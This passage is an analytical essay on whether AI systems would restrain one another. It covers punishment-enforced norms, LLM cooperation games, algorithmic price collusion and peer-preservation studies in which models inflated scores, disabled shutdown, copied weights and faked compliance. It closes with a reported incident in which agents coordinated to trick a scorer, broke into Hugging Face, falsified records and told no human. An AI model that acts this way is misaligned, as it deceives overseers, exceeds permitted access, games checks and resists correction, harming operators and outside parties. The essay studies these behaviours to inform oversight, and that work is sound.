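The same history shows how long people can think something is wrong without acting on it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition describes the many people who heard about the slave trade, were horrified, thought it evil and did nothing. He thinks this gap between what people believe and what they feel compelled to act on is ordinary, and that people usually close it only in part. English ships first carried slaves across the Atlantic in the 1560s, and by the time Parliament acted,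 the trade had taken roughly three-quarters of all the people it would ever take.

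## Would AI systems police one another?

Thomas Thistlewood's neighbours in Jamaica had the power to stop him torturing the people he enslaved, but they had no norm against it. AI systems that outclassed humans might also have near-equals among other AI systems. People who prefer several rival superintelligences to a single one hope the rivals would keep each other in check. This would help humans only if the systems had norms protecting humans and were willing to enforce them.

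### Punishment can support any norm

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled a group whose members punish anyone who breaks a norm and anyone who fails to join in the punishing. They showed that this can sustain any behaviour, even one that makes the whole group worse off. The 2019 review *Punishment* observes that researchers who study the evolution of cooperation have been more interested in the useful norms that punishment can support.

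Suppose ten AI systems sell goods to people and have a norm against warning customers about faults in one another's goods. A system that breaks the norm gains £5 from the grateful customer, but each of the other nine then spends 50p to take £1 of its business, leaving the system that gave the warning £4 worse off. A system that refuses to join in the punishment saves 50p but loses several pounds when the others punish it too. None of these sums depends on how much the customer loses. The same punishment would also support a norm of always warning customers. Once either norm was in place, no system could gain by abandoning it alone.

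Without the rule against shirkers, each system would rather leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, which others can exploit by obeying the norm but never punishing anyone. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, offer a partial answer. Punishing becomes a small burden once nearly everyone obeys, because hardly anyone is left to punish, so fairly weak pressure can sustain it. In their model, competition between groups then favours groups whose norms help their own members. But this competition would not protect outsiders, because a group of AI systems that grew rich by cheating humans would have an advantage over one that dealt honestly with humans.

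Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a harmful norm. They changed the usual public goods game so that each unit a player contributed returned only 0.8 units, split equally among the group's four members. The group would have earned the most if nobody had contributed. Players who could not punish each other contributed 0.7 units a round on average. Players who could punish contributed 3.4, and each earned 10.8 units less over the experiment.

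In a second experiment, more than half of the participants rated contributing nothing to this wasteful project as very inappropriate. They were probably applying a norm of generosity from ordinary life, where it usually does some good. Participants who saw records showing more punishment in earlier rounds also tended to condemn non-contributors more strongly. Only 30 people saw these records, but the result suggests that punishment can make a bad norm seem more legitimate.

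### How language models treat one another

Language models learn from human writing, so they might follow human norms when dealing with each other. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had models play simple two-player games for ten rounds. GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it was unforgiving. If the other player cheated once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 kept cheating until the end. Permanent retaliation strongly deters cheating, but it can also let a single mistake end cooperation for good.

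GPT-4 was worse at games in which both players want to make the same choice but have different favourites. Two people in this position can take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when the other player was alternating, although it did better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move first. The model dates from 2023, so its weaknesses are poor evidence of how current systems would behave.

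*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tests whether models will pay to enforce cooperation. In each round of a public goods game, every model chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group with no sanctions. When Özgür Gürerk and colleagues gave people the same choice in 2006, about a third joined the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all were in it by the end.

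The models varied much more. Some kept cooperation high, while others cooperated less and less, went back and forth, or stuck to one strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate, while some models without this training cooperated consistently. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, reports a similar gap. In one of its games, a model without reasoning training shared its points 96 per cent of the time, while a reasoning model did so only 20 per cent of the time.

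A reasoning model may treat such a game as an exam question. In a single round, the textbook answer is to contribute nothing, and a model that gives this answer might still behave decently towards a real colleague. But the result counts against the expectation that more capable systems will police one another better. A system that calculates its own payoff carefully will leave the punishing to others unless it is penalised for doing so.

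Earlier experiments had found that models could fail to protect a resource they all depended on. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of agents shared a resource, such as a lake they could overfish. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

Much simpler agents, which know nothing of human norms and learn from rewards by trial and error, can learn to cooperate under the threat of punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) simulated such agents in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. The agents cooperated more when they could punish their own partners, and more still when they could also choose partners by reputation. Cooperation was highest when agents could punish both their own partners and agents who had wronged others. But agents received the most reward when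 they punished only their own partners, because each punishment reduces the rewards of both the punisher and the punished. Dasgupta and Musolesi also warn that agents competing for partners may punish cooperators to damage a rival's reputation.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that posts urging other agents to do something were more likely than other posts to draw replies warning that it was risky. This is a mild form of policing that nobody had to organise. But an agent gives up almost nothing by posting a warning, and the agents may have been copying how people behave on forums.

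### Enforcement at the customer's expense

In most of these games, only the players can gain or lose. A market also has customers, and sellers can use sanctions against each other to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. But they learned to charge well above the competitive price, and typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

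The algorithms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other, its rival cut its own price, and over the following rounds both gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 16 for one round, and then both earn 4 in each of the next five rounds. The firm gains 6 from the price cut and then loses 30. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing future cooperation deters each side from undercutting the other, although here the firms cooperate by overcharging the public.

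Calvano's algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which no real firm would tolerate. Language models do not start from nothing, and Sara Fish and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models acting as pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Small, seemingly innocent changes in the wording of their instructions considerably changed how high the prices went. They also found that the prospect of a price war was part of the reason the models kept prices high, so the threat of retaliation again played a part.

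Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite another study in which language-model agents sold several products and divided the markets between them. Evidence from real markets gives these simulations some support. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so the evidence is indirect.

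Human firms form cartels too, so AI systems don't need strange values to do this. But it shows that AI systems can enforce a norm on each other very effectively even when the norm harms everyone outside the group. Human customers can still complain to a competition authority, which can fine the firms. If the sellers were too powerful to fine, customers could only hope that one seller would violate the norm, and the other sellers would punish it for doing so.

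### Models that protect each other from shutdown

An AI system might also cover up for another instead of policing it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models: GPT 5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it had to evaluate another AI agent, the "peer", or manage the server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the peer down. Nobody told the model to prevent the shutdown, only how well the two had worked together in the past.

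All eight models sometimes protected the peer by raising its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its weights to another server, or pretending to comply when they thought people were watching. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Rates varied widely, and these were the most extreme results.

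Potter and colleagues also varied the history between the two agents. The company's records listed a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one, which had worked badly with the model. Models protected good peers more, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The presence of a peer even made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1 per cent when it did not.

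Kahn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer should be able to appeal. Such a refusal still obstructs the people in charge, but they can see it and overrule it, whereas they may never discover a falsified score.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, confirms the direction of these results but not their size. Its rates are within ten percentage points of the original for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but more than twenty points away for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter's team also got different results from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Either way, the 99.7 per cent figure can't be treated as a stable property of the model.

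### Solidarity, imitation or reluctance to harm

These results could mean that AI systems side with each other against humans. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers, who suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". They also suggest that the models may be repeating patterns from human writing, in which people protect their friends and sometimes strangers. Kahn suggests role-playing as another possible explanation.

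If solidarity were the explanation, models should protect other AI systems more than people. The replication tested this on four models by replacing the peer with a human employee who would lose her job if she got a low score. Everything else stayed the same, including the history of working together. The models protected the human about as much as the AI agent, with no significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest preference for AI systems, but it is good evidence against a strong one.

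Reluctance to do harm fits the results better, since it would apply to humans and to peers the model had reason to dislike. Developers train models to avoid hurting people, and a model might extend this to anything that seems able to lose its job or its existence. Imitation of people fits about as well. Human colleagues often give each other generous reviews, and are more generous to those they like. The two explanations overlap, because a model could have learned its reluctance to harm from human writing.

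The scenarios were artificial, and a model that reads about a trusted colleague facing deletion might reasonably interpret the prompt as a story about loyalty. Kahn describes research by Google DeepMind in which models almost stopped scheming to save themselves once the instructions no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the original study, replied that her team's instructions contained no such language. Her team also ran some scenarios with the software that companies use to deploy agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights. That setting was more realistic, but the company and the threatened peer were still fictional.

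The replication suggests that simple misunderstanding is not the main cause. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer by copying its weights, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement that this conflicted with its instructions, and a justification, in 99 per cent of cases. Another language model classified the reasoning, so that figure is probably less exact than it looks. Larger models in the Qwen family tended to protect peers less than smaller ones, which gives some hope that the behaviour will fade. More reasoning also made Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2 less protective, but it made Gemini 3 Flash more so.

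Training may also change the form of the behaviour without removing it. *Peer preservation in LLMs* includes a test of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training after its initial training on text. The combined rate of protective behaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. Between the first stage and the last, copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while pretending to comply under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent, so a developer who checked only for copied weights would have wrongly thought the training was working.

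Why one AI system covers for another matters less for policing than how much the cover-up reduces detection. Suppose an AI system would gain 10 from some misconduct and lose 40 if its operators found out. A monitor that reports the misconduct 30 per cent of the time deters it, because the expected loss is 12. If the monitor is another AI system that covers up half of what it would otherwise report, perhaps out of kindness, the expected loss falls to 6, which is too little to deter the misconduct.

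The experiments do not show that a model would cover up serious harm to people. Most of the peers were just bad at their work, and a person might also hesitate to have a colleague destroyed for failing a test. A model that dislikes harm might well report a peer that was about to hurt someone. A better test would have the peer injure a human and compare how often models report the peer with how often they report a human who does the same.

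### Systems developed in isolation

Trivedi and colleagues think developers' usual approach is wrong, and call it solipsistic, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, adjust it against a fixed measure of what people like, and test it on fixed sets of questions. None of these reacts to what the model does. Once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems do react, so behaviour that scored well in testing can fail.

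Trivedi and colleagues imagine three rival booking systems in San Francisco in 2027. Each learns to make phantom restaurant reservations so that its own users always have a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the false demand. Hundreds of people cannot get a meal, while fully booked restaurants have empty tables. Every system has done what its designers wanted. On this view, giving each system good goals would not be enough, because the harm comes from how the systems respond to each other.

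Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very clever system could reliably predict these responses. They say that widespread use of a new system creates situations with no precedent in its training data, that people may change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting them, and that there are too many people and systems to model in full. Even perfect prediction would not be enough, they argue, because people in an open society expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them, and may resist or withdraw if they cannot.

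Trivedi and colleagues also reject the hope that competition will make AI systems cooperate without any special effort. The conditions that usually sustain cooperation, such as repeated dealings with recognisable partners, are often missing for AI systems, which may deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries. A developer can retrain a system or release it under another name so that a bad reputation no longer attaches to it. The researchers mention a 2025 study in which competition between groups did lead language-model agents to cooperate, but those agents met repeatedly and knew who their partners were.

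They propose that developers test systems among people or other systems that adapt to them, so that a trick that works only until others notice it will score badly. They also want developers to design institutions along with the systems, such as bidding rules, ways of recording reputation, and shared judgements about acceptable conduct. Their third proposal is that developers check how a system affects the skills and choices of the people who use it. Young radiologists who learn their trade from an AI system's annotations, for example, may be unable to catch its mistakes later.

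The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence is mainly cases such as price collusion, polarising recommendation systems and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in prices. These cases show that systems can do collective harm while each follows its own objective. To support the claim in its title, the paper would also need to compare systems developed in isolation with systems developed among others, and these cases do not make that comparison.

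The pricing algorithms are partly evidence against the proposed remedy. Calvano's algorithms learned in the kind of setting that Trivedi and colleagues recommend, against a rival that adapted to them, and they learned to collude. Trivedi and colleagues could reply that a cartel does not fit their definition of cooperation, which is a process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements. They also want institutions, in addition to adaptive tests. But good outcomes would then depend mostly on whoever designs the institutions and decides whose interests count.

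The argument that exploitation defeats itself also depends on the victims being able to respond. A restaurant that loses money from phantom bookings can overbook, demand deposits or stop dealing with the booking system. A system that exploited people who could do none of these things would not undermine itself.

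## Would copies of one model restrain each other?

Copies of one model may not restrain each other, even though they are as equal in power as any agents could be. If equality were enough to produce restraint, they should police each other better than people do. But enforcement also needs somebody who notices an offence and cares enough to act, and an offender who stands to lose later dealings. Copies may not meet any of these conditions.

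### Ten watchers who think alike

Suppose ten watchers see an AI system commit an offence, and each has a 20 per cent chance of ignoring it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten ignore it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they always decide alike, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with a single watcher.

Decisions are correlated when they tend to come out the same because the deciders share a cause. Copies share the most important cause of their decisions, the trained model itself. They are not perfectly correlated, because each has its own instructions and memory, and models usually choose their words partly at random. But even a little correlation makes it much more likely that every watcher ignores an offence. If the ten watchers make a single shared decision in a tenth of cases and decide independently in the rest, all ten ignore the offence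 about 2 per cent of the time, some 200,000 times as often as fully independent watchers would. Adding ninety more copies would hardly reduce the 2 per cent.

Copies of one model can restrain each other better when they have just been doing different things. A copy that has failed at a programming task for six hours may come to treat deleting a test as reasonable, while a second copy that sees only the deletion may flag it as cheating. Developers can make use of this by withholding the first copy's justifications from the copy that checks its work. This does not help much when the fault lies in the model itself, because the second copy has the same fault.

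*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It says that imperfect training could leave a version of Claude with harmful values or mistaken views, and gives this as a reason for people to be able to find and correct such flaws before they spread. Every copy of that version would run on the same weights and probably share the same flaws, so consulting more copies would be a poor substitute for human checks.

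In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applied similar reasoning to all the advanced AI systems in use at one time. He expected them to be so alike that either nearly all or almost none of them would have the goals their developers intended. One of his reasons is that organisations tend to copy each other's methods even after those methods have caused safety problems. If he is right, humans could not count on good systems to restrain bad ones, because the two would rarely exist together.

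Hubinger also thought that similar systems would be harder to catch. A deceptive system with rivals has a reason to act before it is ready, because a rival might act first or its own developer might replace it with a system that has a different goal. An early attempt would probably fail and warn everybody. Systems that share a goal can wait, because any one of them can act on it later. Rivalry could therefore protect humans even if the rivals never punished each other.

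A critic who replied to Hubinger doubted that the systems would have such similar goals. Developers adapt a general model to different jobs with further training, called fine-tuning, which the critic expected to affect whether the model did what people wanted. Hubinger answered that once a model is capable enough, fine-tuning mostly specifies the task and does not change whether the model is really trying to do it. The critic also expected systems to start deceiving people before they were good at hiding it, so smaller deceptions would give people some warning.

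### Whether copies would have anything to quarrel over

A copy that notices an offence still needs a reason to act. People have one partly because their interests conflict, and the victim of an offence often loses something by it. It is less obvious that copies would have conflicting interests.

The critic pointed out that people are built alike and still fail to agree. Even identical systems could come into conflict if they had indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. Twins who each think "I want the cake" have the same thought but want different outcomes, a conflict they would avoid if both wanted their mother to have it. Hubinger expected AI systems to have some indexical preferences, if only because they would work for people who do. A copy negotiating for a buyer would push for a lower price than a copy negotiating for the seller. But he expected such disputes to be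 much less dangerous than a conflict between humans and a system with bad goals.

Some people who expect AI systems to live under shared laws say they have seen no strong argument that copies would automatically act as one. Copies with separate tasks might each care about their own task, and fine-tuning would make them differ in other ways. Large organisations waste a great deal of effort keeping their members informed and in step, and thousands of copies would have the same problem even if they shared an outlook. On this view, AI systems will gradually get better at coordinating, so people will have time to notice and respond.

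The strength of this objection depends on the copies' goals. Imagine two copies keep the accounts of rival firms, and one discovers that the other has hidden a £1 million loss to win a contract. If each copy's goal is for its own firm to succeed, the first has a strong reason to expose the fraud. If both aim to keep their model in use as widely as possible, exposure would set them both back, so the first copy would probably keep quiet. Their separate tasks would make no difference in the second case, because the tasks are only a means to their shared goal.

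Even if the objection is right and self-interested copies do not unite against humans, they may have no reason to protect humans either. In the example, the first copy exposes the fraud because its own firm lost the contract. If the second copy had instead cheated its own firm's pensioners, the first would have lost nothing and might have used the same method.

### A reputation that belongs to the model

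Many copies run for only one task. In the repeated game described earlier, a party that cheats gains 2 and then loses 2 in each later round as punishment, so punishment can deter it only if each further round has at least an even chance of happening. A copy that will stop running this afternoon can't be punished next week, so the threat of punishment then won't deter it if it cares only about its own results.

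But customers usually remember the name of the model, not the copy they dealt with. Suppose one of a thousand copies gains 10 from an offence that becomes public, and every copy then loses 0.05 because customers trust the model less. A copy that cares only about its own results would count a net gain of 9.95. A copy that cares about the results of all thousand would weigh the gain of 10 against a total loss of 50, and would not commit the offence. A shared goal gives copies less reason to police each other, but it can make each of them care much more about how outsiders will react.

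An offence may also look riskier to a copy that realises how many others would reason as it does. Suppose each copy has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being found out. If 10,000 copies face the same temptation and give in, the chance that people catch at least one is about 63 per cent. The copy might therefore hold back from an offence that had looked almost perfectly safe.

This restraint still comes from people outside the group, and it gives copies a motive to cover up each other's offences, because publicity about one copy's offence damages the others. Staff in hospitals and police forces have sometimes protected a guilty colleague for the same reason, although they had their own consciences and plenty of near-equals. Copies that shared a reputation might do so more readily, especially since models already sometimes protect other AI systems from shutdown.

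### Cooperation without threats

Copies might also cooperate without any threat. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two thoroughly rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play only once. Each knows that the other will reason just as well and reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both cheat, and they do better if both cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

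He tried it on twenty friends, who each made a single choice, to cooperate or cheat, that applied to all nineteen others. If both members of a pair cooperated, they got $3 each, and if both cheated, they got $1 each. If only one cheated, the cheat got $5 and the other got nothing. Fourteen friends cheated and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

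Copies of a model might be alike enough for Hofstadter's argument to work, though his friends were not. Suppose a copy playing for the same stakes assigns probability *s* to another copy making the same choice. It can expect 3*s* if it cooperates and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) if it cheats. Cooperating is better when *s* is more than five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

Many decision theorists reject this calculation. They argue that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and that each copy does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without agreeing. Predicting what AI systems will do depends less on knowing who is right than on knowing which way of reasoning a model picks up in training, and human writing contains both.

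In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found a way for players to cooperate that avoids much of this dispute. The players see a single number measuring how similar they are, and can choose to cooperate only if they are similar enough. A player who switched to cheating would become less similar to the other player and lose that player's cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as letting players read each other's code, and simple learning programs learned to cooperate this way.

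Two copies that trusted each other without needing threats could use that trust to finish a customer's work sooner or to rob the customer. Human conspirators are often afraid that one of them will inform on the others, which gives their victims some protection. Copies might have much less to fear from each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program by one specified route, without contact with the others. A mistake had made many of the tasks impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered others were running at the same time, and began leaving each other messages.

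About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers at METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, reconstructed what the agents had done and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. Most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

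The agents mostly hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not run one. Similar models may make similar mistakes, but these agents had also read the same research paper and passed the belief on to each other.

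Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, some perhaps only briefly. Participation climbed rapidly from about 20 per cent once an agent had shown the others that the attack was working. But these agents were not typical copies. They had usually reached the board because they had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used it. The 90 per cent figure therefore measures how readily agents already in such a group went along with the attack, not how many copies would attack a company on their own.

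The agents often recognised that they didn't have permission for the attack, and some asked whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent had hundreds of examples from its peers in front of it. As in the maze experiment, the example of near-equals can weaken restraint.

The agents' ethical objections seldom changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that did refuse to take part, because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so would be a serious ethical risk, but it kept using access it had no right to.

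None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it, but none of these agents tried. Some agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach a human. Some took their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance of none doing so would have been about one in 170,000. So either each agent was extremely unlikely to speak up, or something they shared kept them all silent. The lack of an obvious person to tell may explain much of their silence. Developers could test this by giving agents a simple way to report trouble and seeing how many use it.

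### Pressure and vetoes among the agents

The agents did pressure each other, but usually to advance the group's own project. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and asked them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing the test but would teach the others something. The investigators saw several of these volunteers crash or end their own runs.

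One agent agreed to an experiment of this kind and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. It seems to have done so, although Wijk and colleagues are not certain. Peers can enforce almost any norm, and these agents appealed to promises and fairness to hold one another to a plan to cheat.

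They also had rules for restraining each other. An agent could tell others to wait or stop, or could veto a plan. One agent wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had gone quiet. It announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent reacted furiously when somebody changed its work after it had asked everyone to wait. Most of these rules protected each agent's work from the others' mistakes.

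One veto did protect an outsider. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack, so it objected to deceiving a person but apparently not to breaking into a company.

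The email shows that the effect of a refusal can depend on whether everyone has to agree. Each agent decided for itself whether to attack Hugging Face, so the one that refused reduced the number of attackers by only one. If any agent could have vetoed the attack, that refusal might have stopped all 700. Even strongly correlated copies may include an occasional dissenter, and a veto lets that dissenter stop the rest. But a veto works only if the others allow time for it and respect it. On another occasion, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead.

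### Why the agents worked together

The agents shared discoveries freely, including many that didn't help with their own tasks. They did this even though their short lives removed most of the usual reasons to care about reputation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and very little explicit trade. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Others arranged to send back information after they had finished, when it could no longer help them.

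This looks like the cooperation without threats that Hofstadter had in mind, but there are more ordinary explanations. A general method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, whether or not the agents were copies. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and only 21 as mentioning helping their peers. An agent could have more than one motive, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. If so, the agents may have been collaborating as OpenAI had taught them to, but in a setting where it did not want them to.

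The agents' similarity probably made it easier for them to cooperate. They often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while working on a similar problem. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. But the agents did not behave like a single mind. They used separate names, and at least 19 of them started signing their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. They duplicated work, got in each other's way and rejected each other's theories.

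This disorder gives some support to doubts that copies would automatically unify, though several hundred badly organised agents were still enough to break into Hugging Face. Hubinger thought that similar systems would wait for a better moment, but these agents did not. They were trying to pass a test and showed little interest in hiding from people, so their failure to wait is only weak evidence about systems with larger goals.

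The agents' peers did not end the attack either. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. At least 7 per cent of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small and obvious,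 but they could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The incident also has no comparison group. A mixed group of agents from unrelated developers, given the same impossible tasks and message board, might have behaved just as badly. A group of 1,200 people might have too, if Adam Smith was right that conscience fails most when everyone nearby has the same bias.

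The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to go through them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, so this was much like asking one copy to watch another. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model would help show whether this leniency came from the model's similarity to the agents or from ordinary carelessness.
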